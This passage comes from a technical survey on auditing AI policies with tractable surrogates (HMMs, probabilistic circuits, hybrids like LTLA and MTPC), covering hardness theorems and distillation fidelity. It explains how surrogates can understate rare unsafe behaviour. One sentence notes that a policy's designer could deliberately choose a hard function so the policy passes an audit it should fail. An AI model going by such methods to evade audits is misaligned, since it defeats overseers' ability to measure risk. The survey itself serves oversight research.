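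Zhao and colleagues tested how much the output step matters by giving an HMM the transformer's output step (logits) and a two-layer transformer the HMM's (mixtures). On all three datasets, both models predicted better with logits. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the HMM with logits did about as well as the ordinary transformer. On a larger sample of Wikipedia, it did better than the transformer with mixtures but not as well as the ordinary one. The models were tiny, with at most 128 hidden states or dimensions. The HMM with logits also had about twice as many parameters as the plain HMM, while the two transformers were the same size, so comparing the transformers gives better evidence of the output step's effect.

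An auditor can't use this repair. The backward calculation works because an HMM's predictions are weighted sums, so the program can add up all possible futures one step at a time. Exponentiating and rescaling prevents this step-by-step addition, so the auditor has to go back to listing continuations.

### Why the wrong tokens are connected

The strength of the connection between two positions in a transformer depends on the text, whereas a circuit's designer decides in advance how groups of variables combine. Most circuits used in practice follow a variable tree (vtree), a binary tree with one variable at each leaf, and every product divides its variables the way the tree does. For a text of four tokens, one vtree first joins token 1 to token 2 and token 3 to token 4, then joins the two pairs. Another starts by joining 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. An HMM's vtree is a chain that splits off one token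 at a time.

Researchers impose this restriction on circuits because it makes more queries tractable. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) notes that multiplying two circuits with the same vtree produces a circuit that is at most quadratically larger. If the vtrees differ, the multiplication can be #P-hard. Dang and colleagues can multiply an HMM and a finite automaton into a single larger HMM because both process text from left to right.

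To measure how strongly a model can connect two groups of variables, Zhao, Liu and colleagues use separation rank. For a function f over groups A and B, it is the smallest R for which

f(x_A, x_B) = Σᵣ gᵣ(x_A) · hᵣ(x_B), with r running from 1 to R

A probability distribution has rank 1 if the two groups, A and B, are independent. If each group is a single token and the two tokens are always identical, with V equally likely values, the sum needs one term for each value, so the rank is V. If each group has 16 tokens and B is an exact copy of A, the rank is V¹⁶.

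In an HMM, the rank between a prefix and its continuation is at most the number of hidden states, so copying 16 arbitrary tokens exactly would take V¹⁶ states. More generally, when a vtree separates a group of variables from the rest, the rank between the two is at most the circuit's width at that split, which is the number of different functions of the group that the rest of the circuit can use.

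Even so, Zhao and colleagues show in their first theorem that every vtree has some split of the variables for which the circuit's separation rank is comparable to a transformer's. The logarithm of the rank grows roughly as T log d for a circuit with T variables and width d, and as d log d for a transformer whose internal representation has d dimensions. These rates are comparable because Zhao and colleagues treat T and d as similar in size.

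The paper's proof gives only an upper limit for the circuit, but a simple example reaches ranks this high. If every token in a 32-token text appears twice in a row, and A holds the first token of each pair and B the second, the rank is V¹⁶. A circuit whose tree joins neighbouring tokens still needs a width of only V, because it handles each pair separately. The tree therefore determines which connections the circuit can represent with a small width.

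Zhao and colleagues tested this by training circuits on sequences of random tokens with repeats. In one dataset, each token was immediately repeated, and in the other, the second half of the sequence repeated the first. The two circuits differed only in the order of the leaves on their trees. The table gives the average loss per token on new sequences (lower is better).

| Model | Each token repeated immediately | Second half repeats the first |
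|---|---|---|
| Circuit that joins neighbours | 3.158 | 6.297 |
| Circuit that joins matching positions in the two halves | 6.283 | 3.144 |
| Transformer | 3.018 | 3.018 |

Half of the tokens are random, so even a perfect model can't reach zero loss. The circuits with the wrong tree had twice the transformer's loss, about what a model would get by treating every token as random, so they had learned almost nothing about the repetition.

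Real text has both local and distant connections, so no single tree fits it well. The practical effect is less clear. Zhao and colleagues also trained transformers whose attention had to follow a fixed tree. On the Penn Treebank, the loss was 3.818 for an unrestricted transformer, 3.827 with one tree and 3.871 with another. The difference between 3.818 and 3.827 is about as large as the reported uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about fixed connections comes mainly from synthetic data.

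A possible remedy is to mix circuits with different trees. The mixture is still decomposable, so marginals remain exact, and it can compactly represent some distributions that no single-tree circuit can. The table compares the best single tree with two ways of training a mixture. The air-travel data are short requests for flight information.

| Data | Best single tree | Mixture of separately trained circuits | Mixture trained from scratch |
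|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of repetition | 6.219 | 5.431 | 6.117 |
| Air-travel requests | 6.975 | 6.779 | 6.755 |
| Penn Treebank | 6.527 | 6.527 | 6.531 |

Mixtures helped on the synthetic data, helped a little on the air-travel requests, and made no difference on the Penn Treebank, even with nine trees. Zhao and colleagues blame the training methods, and the synthetic result supports this explanation. An equal mixture of two circuits gives every sequence at least half the probability that the better circuit gives it, so for 32 tokens its loss per token is at most about 0.02 higher than the better circuit's. A mixture of two circuits as good as the matched ones in the copying experiment should therefore have scored about 3.2, not 5.4.

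A mixture also makes some audit questions harder. An automaton that detects an unsafe phrase reads from left to right, which doesn't match the structure of a tree that joins distant positions. Exact answers about phrases could become intractable for that part of the mixture, even though marginals stay easy to compute.

### Adding hidden states

A larger HMM can carry more context, but with h hidden states its transition table has h² entries. Zhang, Dang and colleagues use Monarch matrices to reduce the computation and memory this requires. They arrange the hidden states in a square grid and split each transition into two stages, one that changes the row and one that changes the column. Each stage uses many small tables instead of a single large one. Processing a token then takes about 2h^(3/2) operations instead of h². With 262,144 states, this is 256 times fewer operations, and the memory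 needed for training drops from 288 to 65 gigabytes.

This let them increase the number of hidden states from 32,768 to 524,288, which raises the limit on context from 15 bits to 19. On text8, a dataset of Wikipedia text reduced to letters and spaces, the loss fell from 1.69 to 1.57 bits per character. A diffusion model, a neural model that generates text by gradually refining noise, achieved 1.47 or lower.

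The gap is much larger for whole tokens. On the One Billion Word benchmark, the Monarch HMM lowered perplexity from 320.78 to 190.34, while the diffusion model's perplexity was at most 40.24. Perplexity roughly expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained these HMMs on text rather than on a language model's outputs, so the results measure how well HMMs fit language but not how faithfully they copy a particular model.

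When Yidou-Weng and colleagues used Monarch matrices to copy GPT-2, they saw no clear benefit for the same amount of computation. A Monarch HMM with 16,384 states was not significantly better than an ordinary one with 1,024. The two groups' different training methods may explain some of the disagreement.

HMMs may also fail to use the states they already have. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu (2026) used small image crops to train circuits whose hidden states form a tree instead of a chain, with the number of states ranging from 16 to 2,048. Each doubling of the number of states raises the limit on mutual information between two parts of an image by one bit, but the amount the circuits learned rose by only 0.23 bits on average. With 2,048 states, the limit is 11 bits, and the circuits learned 3.62. The data contained at least 8.37 bits by a neural network's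 estimate, so there was more mutual information to learn.

Part of the difficulty is that hidden states have to become different from one another during training. Shao and Liu prove that states which start identical receive identical updates and stay identical, so the starting point matters. Their only test on text trained a 512-state HMM from 13 different starting points. The HMMs that most decisively assigned each text to a few states after two rounds of training tended to fit best in the end.

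It isn't known whether text HMMs waste as much of their capacity as these image circuits do. If they do, that would help explain how an HMM that can hold 12 bits of context could lose the one bit that distinguishes "coach" from "employee".

### Letting the language model read the prefix

Yidou-Weng and colleagues' own solution, called Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), relies on the fact that only the calculation about the future has to be tractable. A neural network can read the past. LTLA therefore replaces the HMM's reading of the prefix with the language model's and keeps the HMM for the rest:

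1. The language model reads the prefix and produces its usual internal summary, a list of 1,280 numbers for GPT-2 large.
2. A small trained layer converts the summary into a probability for each of the HMM's hidden states.
3. For each candidate next token, the HMM updates these probabilities in one step. This avoids running the language model once for every token in the vocabulary.
4. The program combines the updated probabilities with the HMM's backward table, which is the same for every prefix, as in Ctrl-G.

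To find the probability of a condition after a given prefix, an auditor takes the same weighted average as with a plain HMM, but the neural network supplies the weights. To train the system, Yidou-Weng and colleagues generated 10 million texts with GPT-2 and cut each at a random point. They then left GPT-2 unchanged and adjusted the HMM and the new layer together to make the second part of each text as probable as possible given the first.

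The two-state HMM from the previous section, where the risk was 0.068 from state 1 and 0.271 from state 2, shows how this helps. Suppose the plain HMM gives state 1 a probability of 0.7 after each of two prefixes, so its answer is 0.129 for both. If the neural network gives state 1 a probability of 0.95 after one prefix and 0.45 after the other, the answers become 0.078 and 0.180.

But the hybrid's answer can't go below 0.068 or above 0.271 in any context, because the hybrid can only mix the futures that the HMM's states provide. If some context makes the original almost certain to produce an unsafe token, the hybrid will still report at most 0.271. The limit of log₂ h bits also still applies, because the neural network makes better use of the hidden states but doesn't add any.

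In tests on GPT-2's text, LTLA lowered perplexity by roughly 10–15% compared with a plain HMM. The improvement was largest for the next token, where perplexity was 60% lower, and shrank further on because the prefix has the most direct effect on the first few tokens. An auditor interested in a long harmful response would therefore see less than the 60% reduction. A more elaborate layer, or retraining GPT-2 along with the HMM, improved the fit further but made the system slower.

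LTLA's better fit made little difference to steering. The fall in toxicity mentioned earlier, from 0.254 to 0.015, compares LTLA with unsteered GPT-2, and a plain HMM already reached 0.016. Yidou-Weng and colleagues call these figures average toxicity in their summary, but their full table lists them as probabilities. The figures match the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in the TRACE experiments. The average score of the most toxic continuation fell only from 0.163 with the plain HMM to 0.152 with LTLA.

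Both methods always succeeded at writing a sentence that contained given words, but LTLA's sentences were somewhat closer to human-written ones. LTLA scored 0.321 on BLEU-4, which counts matching word sequences, and the plain HMM scored 0.290. Generating text with LTLA took 14% longer than with GPT-2 alone.

LTLA can also handle context that an ordinary HMM can't process, such as images. Yidou-Weng and colleagues attached an HMM with 152,100 states to Qwen2-VL, a model that describes images, and used the HMM to make captions less toxic. The neural network's summary covers the image as well as the text, so the HMM's predictions can depend on both.

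The hybrid's calculation about the future is still exact, given the state probabilities that the network supplies, but the auditor can no longer ask exact questions about the context. In a plain HMM, the tokens of the prefix are variables, so the auditor can ask which words were probably there if the text ends in an unsafe phrase, or average the risk over every possible prefix. In the hybrid, the prefix passes through a neural network, so the auditor has to supply contexts one at a time. Finding the most dangerous context is then a search problem, as it is with the original model.

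The hybrid's answers can also contradict one another. The risk after a prefix should equal the average of the risks after each possible next token, weighted by that token's probability. This always holds in a plain HMM, but in LTLA the network processes each longer prefix afresh, so the answers may not agree. LTLA could give a risk of 5% now, while its answers one token later average 8%. Both figures would be exact for the HMM, but they can't both be right about the original. An auditor could use such contradictions as an easily checked warning sign, although answers that agree could still be wrong.

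### Building a new model for each context

The language model can also set all of a circuit's probabilities, not just the starting state. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (Grivas, Loconte and colleagues, 2025) does this to speed up models that generate text one byte at a time (a byte is usually one letter in English). Its system, MTPC, drafts up to 16 bytes at once.

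Earlier systems of this kind often treated the bytes in a draft as independent. Asked for a capital of South Africa, such a system might assign "Cape Town" and "Pretoria" equal probability and write "Cretoria". MTPC avoids this by having the language model read the context and produce a new circuit that can represent the connections between the next few bytes. The original model then checks the draft and rejects bytes as needed, so the final text has the same distribution as the original model's own output. MTPC made EvaByte, a byte-level model, 5.15 times faster, and a byte-level version of Llama 3.2 3B 2.24 times faster.

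Because the circuit's token distributions change with the context, its answers aren't confined to a fixed range, as LTLA's are. The limit of log₂ h bits on the information the context can carry about the future doesn't apply either. Within the window, an auditor could compute the exact probability of any string under the circuit. The original's checks would also give some idea of the circuit's accuracy, since the original accepts more of the draft when the two distributions are closer. But the window is only 16 bytes, or about three English words, which is too short for most harmful responses.

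Yidou-Weng and colleagues considered predicting a whole new HMM for each prefix but decided against it. The program would have to repeat the backward calculation after every token, so its running time would grow with the square of the text's length. This matters less for auditing than for steering, because an auditor with one question about a context needs only one backward calculation. Training such a model to predict hundreds of tokens ahead would be harder.

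Ahmed and colleagues build an even more local model, around a single sampled continuation. For each position in the sample, a network that fills in blanks gives the probability of every possible token, assuming the rest of the sample stays the same. The program treats the positions as independent, which gives a simple distribution over texts similar to the sample. It can then compute the exact average of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each text's content). A neural classifier scores the sample for toxicity, and the program uses the classifier's slope at the sample to estimate the average score of the similar texts. In a test on Llama-3.2 1B with 400 prompts, the method reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of ten from 37.25% to 0.25%. Choosing the least toxic of several complete samples reduced it to 2.75%. The method takes full account of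 the context and doesn't need a list of forbidden phrases, but only the average embedding is exact. An unsafe continuation that looks nothing like the sample has almost no effect on the estimate, even if the original model is quite likely to write it.

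## Distributions that no small tractable circuit can approximate

Some of the losses in the previous section may come from poor training, in which case a larger or better-trained circuit would reduce them. A large enough circuit can represent any distribution over texts of a fixed length by giving every text its own branch, like a lookup table. That circuit would need as many branches as there are texts, so the useful question is whether a small one exists, meaning one whose size grows at most polynomially with the number of variables.

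Some distributions require a huge tractable circuit even if the auditor accepts a small error in the copy. Theorists constructed these distributions deliberately, and the details of the proofs show how much carries over to trained policies.

### A copy that would solve satisfiability

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether any setting of a formula's yes/no variables makes the formula true. "X₁ and not X₂" has one solution, and "X₁ and not X₁" has none. The problem is NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case.

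Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, show that a program which could always produce a good tractable copy would solve it. They take a formula f over the variables X₁ to Xₙ and add one more variable, Y:

f′ = (Y and f) or (not Y and X₁ and X₂ and … and Xₙ)

The solutions of f′ are the solutions of f, each with Y true, plus one extra solution in which Y is false and every X is true. Let P be the uniform distribution over these solutions. If f has k solutions, then P(Y) = k/(k + 1). This is 0 for "X₁ and not X₁", 1/2 for "X₁ and not X₂" and 3/4 for "X₁ or X₂", which has three solutions. So P(Y) is 0 if f has no solutions and at least 1/2 otherwise.

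Suppose a program can turn f′ into a model Q that gives exact marginals and is within a total variation distance of 1/4 from P. Then Q(Y) differs from P(Y) by less than 1/4. Q(Y) is below 1/4 if f has no solution and above 1/4 if f has one, so a single fast query decides whether f has a solution. Finding Q is therefore NP-hard.

The argument assumes only that Q's marginals can be computed quickly, so it applies to HMMs, all other decomposable circuits, and any future model with this property. It also covers KL divergence, because a KL divergence below 1/8 (in nats) implies a total variation distance below 1/4.

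Copies of language models are probably far above that limit, so they could improve a great deal before the theorem constrained them. If a copy's perplexity on the original's texts is 10% higher than the original's own, the divergence is ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095 per token, or about 3 for a text of 32 tokens, which is more than 20 times the limit.

The theorem also shows only that the copy is hard to find, and the copy may still be small. If f has exactly one solution, P has two possible outcomes and a tiny circuit represents it perfectly, but building that circuit requires knowing the solution.

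A more important difference from auditing is that the program in this proof receives the formula f′ but can't draw samples from P. If it could, it wouldn't need a copy, because when f has a solution, at least half of all samples have Y true, and 20 samples would almost certainly include one of these. A neural policy produces samples whenever it runs, so this proof doesn't show that copying a policy from its outputs is hard.

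### Counting terms in a small matrix

An older argument shows that some distributions need large circuits, whatever method is used to find them. In *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*, Martens and Medabalimi (2014) consider strings of bits whose second half repeats the first. For strings of four bits, the table has a 1 where the halves match.

| First half | Second half 00 | Second half 01 | Second half 10 | Second half 11 |
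|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Consider a shallow circuit, with one layer of products under a single sum. It has to build this matrix by adding up terms of the form g(first half) × h(second half). Suppose one term is positive in the first two diagonal cells. Then g and h are both positive for 00 and for 01, so the term is also positive where the first half is 00 and the second is 01. The matrix has a 0 there, and no other term can cancel the error, because a circuit's weights are never negative. Each term can therefore cover only one diagonal cell, and the circuit needs four terms. For strings of n bits it needs 2ⁿᐟ², or about a million when n is 40. (The rank of the matrix, which is the separation rank from the previous section, gives the same number even if negative weights are possible.)

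Allowing errors does little to reduce the number of terms a circuit needs. In the small matrix, a circuit with three terms can cover three diagonal cells and leave out the fourth, at a total variation distance of 1/4. Martens and Medabalimi prove a general bound for circuits that put up to a quarter of their probability on strings whose halves don't match, and whose probabilities for the matching strings differ by a factor of up to two. Such a circuit still needs at least 2ⁿᐟ²/12 terms, or about 87,000 when n is 40.

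One extra layer solves this particular problem, because the circuit can first join each bit to its partner and then needs only on the order of n nodes. Martens and Medabalimi show that each additional layer of products lets a compact circuit represent some function that shallower circuits can't represent compactly. Adding layers eventually stops helping, because any small circuit has an equivalent with depth on the order of (log n)² and size at most about the cube of the original's.

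### The Sauerhoff function and the price of determinism

For circuits of any depth, Leland and Choi use a function that Martin Sauerhoff devised. Its input is an n × n grid of bits, and it combines two conditions:

- R holds if the number of rows whose total is divisible by 3 is odd.
- C holds if the number of columns whose total is divisible by 3 is odd.

The Sauerhoff function is true if at least one of R and C holds. In a 3 × 3 grid with the rows 111, 100 and 010, the row totals are 3, 1 and 1. The first total is divisible by 3, so R holds. The column totals are 2, 2 and 1, none of which is divisible by 3, so C fails. The function is true for this grid because R holds.

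Each condition is easy to check by itself. A decision diagram that reads the grid row by row needs to track only the current row's total modulo 3 and whether the number of divisible rows so far is odd, which makes six combinations for any grid size. A second diagram does the same for C, column by column. Joining the two diagrams with a sum node gives a circuit of size O(n²) that assigns positive probability to exactly the grids for which the function is true. The circuit is decomposable, so its marginals are fast to compute. It isn't deterministic, because a grid that meets both conditions makes both branches nonzero. Such a grid gets twice the probability of a grid that meets only one.

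Leland and Choi prove that a decomposable and deterministic circuit needs size 2^Ω(n) even to approximate this distribution to within a total variation distance of about 1/16. Ω(n) means that the exponent grows at least in proportion to n. The notation leaves the constant of proportionality unspecified, so the theorem doesn't give a minimum circuit size for any particular grid. Unlike the satisfiability result, the theorem doesn't depend on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP.

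The reason resembles the matrix argument. A product node combines every accepted filling of one part of the grid with every accepted filling of another part. Theorists call the resulting set of grids a rectangle. The solutions of R form two rectangles. In one, the top half of the grid has an odd number of divisible rows and the bottom half has an even number, and in the other this is reversed. The solutions of C also form two rectangles, using the left and right halves. These four rectangles cover every solution, but they overlap.

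A deterministic circuit of size s divides the solutions into at most s rectangles that cannot overlap. Sauerhoff proved that the number of such rectangles must grow exponentially with n, even if they misclassify almost a quarter of all grids. In Leland and Choi's proof, misclassifying a quarter of the grids corresponds to a distance of 1/16.

In an audit, decomposability lets a surrogate compute how probable an unsafe action is, and adding determinism lets it find the context that most probably led to that action. For some original policies, a surrogate that answers only the first question can be small, but one with the structure for both must be exponentially larger, even if small errors are allowed. An auditor who needs only probabilities therefore has no reason to require determinism.

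The theorem limits a kind of circuit, but it doesn't make the second question itself hard. For this distribution, a most likely grid is easy to name because any grid that meets both conditions qualifies, such as the all-zero grid when n is odd or a grid with a single 1 when n is even. An auditor may likewise be able to find the most likely context in a non-deterministic surrogate by some other method, but without a general guarantee that the search will be fast.

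### Fast answers without a small circuit

Dropping determinism doesn't always help. Martens and Medabalimi found a distribution whose marginals are fast to compute but which no small decomposable circuit of any depth can represent. The distribution picks a spanning tree of m points at random, with one yes/no variable for each possible link. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the points without forming a loop. Four points, for example, have six possible links and therefore 64 sets of links, of which 16 are spanning trees.

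A classical theorem gives the number of spanning trees that contain certain links and avoid others as a determinant, which a computer can calculate quickly. Every marginal of the uniform distribution over spanning trees is therefore easy to compute, but a decomposable circuit for this distribution must have a size above 2^(m/30,240).

The proof extends the matrix argument to deep circuits. Martens and Medabalimi show that a circuit of size s equals a sum of at most s² terms g × h, where g and h depend on separate groups of links, each containing between a third and two thirds of the links. Every term must be zero on every set of links that isn't a spanning tree. This restricts a term whenever three links form a triangle with two links in g's group and one in h's. Because neither function depends on all three links, the term must be zero either whenever both of the first two links are present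 or whenever the third one is. At least m³/60 triangles restrict each term in this way. Each term can therefore be positive on only a tiny share of the spanning trees, and covering all of them takes exponentially many terms.

The bound is very weak at practical sizes. For 30,240 points, it implies only that the circuit's size is above 2, and it reaches a million only at about 600,000 points. Martens and Medabalimi expect that a tighter analysis would improve the constant a lot. The bound applies only to exact circuits and to sequences of circuits whose error shrinks to zero, so it does not rule out a small circuit that comes within some fixed distance, such as 1/16.

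The example shows that a distribution can have fast exact marginals without having a small decomposable circuit. In *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization*, Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked whether a wider class of circuits captures every function with fast marginals. That class includes models built on determinants, which can represent the spanning-tree distribution.

Under an assumption slightly weaker than P ≠ NP, some functions whose marginals are fast to compute have no small circuit even in the wider class. Every small circuit in that class can also quickly add up the probabilities of all inputs with a given number of ones, such as all situations in which exactly three alarms are on. Broadrick and colleagues construct a function whose marginals are fast to compute but for which these sums are hard.

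They also identify a query that does match the class. It asks for sums in which every value of every variable carries an arbitrary weight, much like the token weights in TRACE. If a program can compute these sums quickly on an idealised computer with exact real arithmetic, the function must have a small circuit. An auditor who fails to find a small circuit for an original should therefore not conclude that exact marginals are impossible, because a tractable model of another kind might still supply them.

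### Circuits that can't share or reorder

Many programs that learn circuits from data restrict the circuit's structure, which can mean that a larger circuit is needed to represent the same distribution. A common restriction is to use each node's result only once, which makes the circuit a tree. *On the Expressive Power of Tree-Structured Probabilistic Circuits* (Yin and Zhao, 2024) proves that this increase in size is less than exponential, because any circuit of polynomial size over n variables has an equivalent tree of size n^O(log n).

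For 1,024 variables, ignoring constants, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, compared with about 10³⁰⁸ for 2ⁿ. Neither circuit would fit in any computer. The bound can't be improved much, because Martens and Medabalimi had already described a function that an ordinary circuit computes with size O(n^(4/3)), while a tree-shaped one needs n^Ω(log n). Yin and Zhao add that very shallow trees do worse. For one distribution that an ordinary circuit represents with size O(n log n), any tree whose depth grows more slowly than log n must be larger than every polynomial. The HMM circuits in earlier sections avoid this growth in size by reusing each hidden state's value in all the states of the neighbouring step.

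Another restriction is the single variable tree (vtree) from the previous section, which Zhao and colleagues prove can make a circuit much larger. They start with two functions, A and B, that each have a small circuit on some vtree, but no single vtree gives both a small circuit. They then define a function F with an extra switch variable, so that F equals A when the switch is on and B when it is off.

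A decomposable circuit for F is easy to build, with one branch for each position of the switch. If F also had a small circuit on a single vtree, fixing the switch at "on" would leave a small circuit for A on that vtree, and fixing it at "off" would leave one for B on the same vtree. This would contradict the choice of A and B.

The theorem assumes that such a pair exists. Zhao and colleagues credit earlier work by de Colnet and Mengel with separations that need no assumption. For decision diagrams, the Sauerhoff function's conditions R and C form such a pair. If both had small diagrams on one vtree, a program could combine them into a small diagram for the whole function, which the 2^Ω(n) bound rules out.

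A single vtree can handle both copying patterns from the previous section, immediate repeats and a repeated first half. In a text of 32 tokens, it groups tokens 1, 2, 17 and 18, then tokens 3, 4, 19 and 20, and so on. It needs a width of V², where V is the vocabulary size. That is polynomial, but for GPT-2's vocabulary it is about 2.5 billion, so a circuit can be impractically large and still count as small in these theorems.

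Zhao and colleagues also show that, under the same assumption as Broadrick's group, no fast program can convert every circuit from one vtree to another, even if the circuit is deterministic. So an auditor who fits a surrogate on a vtree that doesn't suit the automaton for unsafe phrases can't count on converting it afterwards.

### A small distance and a large relative error

Even if an auditor obtains a circuit within a small total variation distance of the original, that circuit can still have a large error on a rare event, as an example in the first section showed.

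Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, an earlier version of their paper, give a recipe for copies that look excellent and are badly wrong about one event. Let A be an event with probability δ under the original P, and choose any factor K. The copy Q divides the probability of every outcome in A by K and scales up all other outcomes slightly to compensate:

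Q(x) = P(x)/K for x in A

Q(x) = P(x) · (1 − δ/K)/(1 − δ) for all other x

The total variation distance is δ(1 − 1/K), which is at most δ for any K. Suppose A is an unsafe response with a true probability of one in 10,000.

| K | Probability of A under the copy | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00009 | 0.00014 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00010 | 0.00059 |
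| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00010 | 0.00128 |

All three copies are far closer to the original than the theorems above require, but the last one understates the risk by a factor of a million. The KL divergence grows only in proportion to log K, and it becomes infinite only if the copy gives zero probability to something the original can do.

Conversely, if a copy gets every marginal right to within a factor of 1 + ε, its total variation distance from the original is at most ε/2. Relative accuracy is therefore the stronger requirement, and an auditor of rare events needs it. To bound a one-in-a-million risk using total variation distance, the auditor would need a distance of about one in a million, and conditioning on a rare context can magnify the error further.

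The guarantee for the most probable outcome is similarly weak. A distance below ε guarantees that the highest probability of any single outcome is correct to within ε. But there are so many possible 32-token texts that even the most likely one may have a probability far below ε. Leland and Choi give an example of two distributions whose highest probabilities agree to within ε, although the distributions never produce the same outcome.

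Rare events also bring back the difficulty that sampling removed from the satisfiability proof. Consider a policy that draws n random bits and acts unsafely exactly when they satisfy a formula f. The policy is easy to run, and its probability of acting unsafely is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. With 100 variables and one solution, that is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A surrogate that never acts unsafely is trivial to build and is an almost perfect copy by total variation distance. A surrogate that is accurate to within a factor of two must give zero if f has no solution and a positive number otherwise, so building one for every formula is as hard as satisfiability. Tolerating absolute error can therefore make copying easy by allowing the copy to omit the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

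An auditor who has a surrogate may still be unable to compute its distance from another model. *Computational Explorations of Total Variation Distance* (2025) cites earlier proofs that no algorithm can decide whether the total variation distance between two HMMs exceeds a given threshold for every pair of HMMs. Approximating the distance to within a given absolute error is #P-hard. The first result depends on texts of unlimited length, since a program could in principle list every text if their length were limited. Both results concern pairs of HMMs, but a neural original is unlikely to be easier to compare.

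### How much of this applies to trained policies

These theorems describe worst cases. NP-hardness means that no fast program is likely to handle every formula, but practical solvers handle many large ones. Theorists chose the grids and spanning trees while looking for hard cases. None of the proofs shows that a policy trained to drive or to write text resembles them, or gives a test for which trained policies are easy to copy. Martens and Medabalimi ask whether the distributions that people want to model differ fundamentally from their spanning trees. Leland and Choi leave open whether a looser tolerance would make it possible to learn good copies of a broad family of distributions.

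The theorems are probably not what limits the performance of the language-model copies in earlier sections. The distances between those copies and the original models seem to be far outside the range that the satisfiability proof and the Sauerhoff bound cover. Shao and Liu's circuits also used only a fraction of their capacity, which suggests that better training could help.

Some trained policies may nevertheless contain structure that is hard to approximate. The Sauerhoff function is hard because it combines two simple conditions on the same inputs, and each is easier to check when the inputs are read in a different order. A language model that tracks a document's layout and its argument at the same time might do something similar, though the theorem does not imply that it does.

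Under standard assumptions, the theorems rule out a general method that turns every original into a small, accurate and tractable copy. An auditor therefore can't trust a surrogate merely because a good learning program produced it, and has to check each one against its original. Worst cases matter more when the policy's designer wants it to pass an audit it should fail, because the designer can deliberately choose a hard function.

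## How closeness to the original is measured

To show how close a surrogate is to its original, researchers mostly report either the average KL divergence or the agreement rate, which is the share of test inputs on which both models give the same top answer. An auditor cannot tell directly from either measure how wrong the surrogate's answer to a particular query could be.

### Agreement rates

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, copied image classifiers into networks of the same design, so a copy could in principle match its original perfectly by ending up with the same weights. The copy of a small network that reads handwritten digits gave the original's answer on more than 99% of test images. Agreement stayed below 80% for a larger network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the training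 data. The highest agreement on these photographs, 86%, came from copying a group of five networks into one.

Larger copies and more varied images helped only a little. With heavily altered images, the copies didn't match their originals even on the data used to train them. In a simplified test, agreement on the training images rose from 79% after 300 passes through the data to only 83% after 5,000. But when Stanton and colleagues started the copy from a blend of random weights and the original's weights, with at least 37.5% from the original, agreement reached nearly 100%. So a near-perfect copy existed, but ordinary training didn't find it. An auditor who fits a tree or an HMM can't start from the original's weights, because these models share no weights with the network.

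An agreement rate also needs a baseline. If one model is right 75% of the time and another 95%, they must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if they are unrelated. Stanton and colleagues therefore made a second copy in the same way from a different, independently trained original, and measured how often it agreed with the first original. It often agreed nearly as much as the first original's own copy did. A tree copied from some other driving network would also brake at red lights, so an auditor should check how often such a tree agrees with the audited network before treating 90% agreement as evidence of a close copy.

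Later work has mostly confirmed that copies match the original less closely than their accuracy suggests. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 models on images, sound and text. One of their controls replaced the original's outputs with equal probabilities for every class, which carry no information about the original. Real copies were often only slightly closer to the original than the controls were. Where copying clearly worked, agreement rose more on inputs the original got wrong than on those it got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues see this as a danger, because the copy inherits mistakes. For an auditor it is mildly good news, because the copy has to reproduce the original's mistakes. Part of the difference may be that the controls already agreed with the original on most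 inputs it got right, which left less room for improvement there.

The benefit of learning from the original's outputs also depends on the amount of data. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found that with a tenth of the training photographs, learning from the original's probabilities raised accuracy by 25 percentage points over learning from plain labels. Softening the labels without using the original raised it by 0.4 points. With all the photographs, the gains were 2.1 and 0.5 points. The original's outputs therefore carry information that generic softening lacks, but a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the copy matches the original.

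*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) uses a linear surrogate to separate accuracy from fidelity. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model accounted for 92% of the variation in those predictions. The table shows how much of the variation in the real costs each model accounted for.

| Model | Share of variation in real costs |
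|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted directly to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear copy of the network | 0.67 |

The copy had high fidelity but was less accurate than a linear model, because the network's advantage over the linear model was in the 8% that the copy left out. Unsafe behaviour could just as easily be in that 8%.

In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of incomes. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top tenth of incomes, but the copy predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle range and more accurately than the network in the top tenth.

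Perplexity can hide differences in the same way. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026), Shubham, Vyas and colleagues adjusted distilled language models to prefer ethical answers. Their measure of ethics improved by 5.3% to 8.6%, while perplexity worsened by at most 1.6%. Two versions of a model can therefore have almost the same perplexity but differ in behaviour that matters to an auditor. Shubham and colleagues suggest that copies lose such behaviour because it is rare in the training texts. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report the losses that matter for the intended use, instead of inferring success from a score that stayed high. In an audit, those are the losses that affect the answers to the auditor's queries.

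### Four measures for language models

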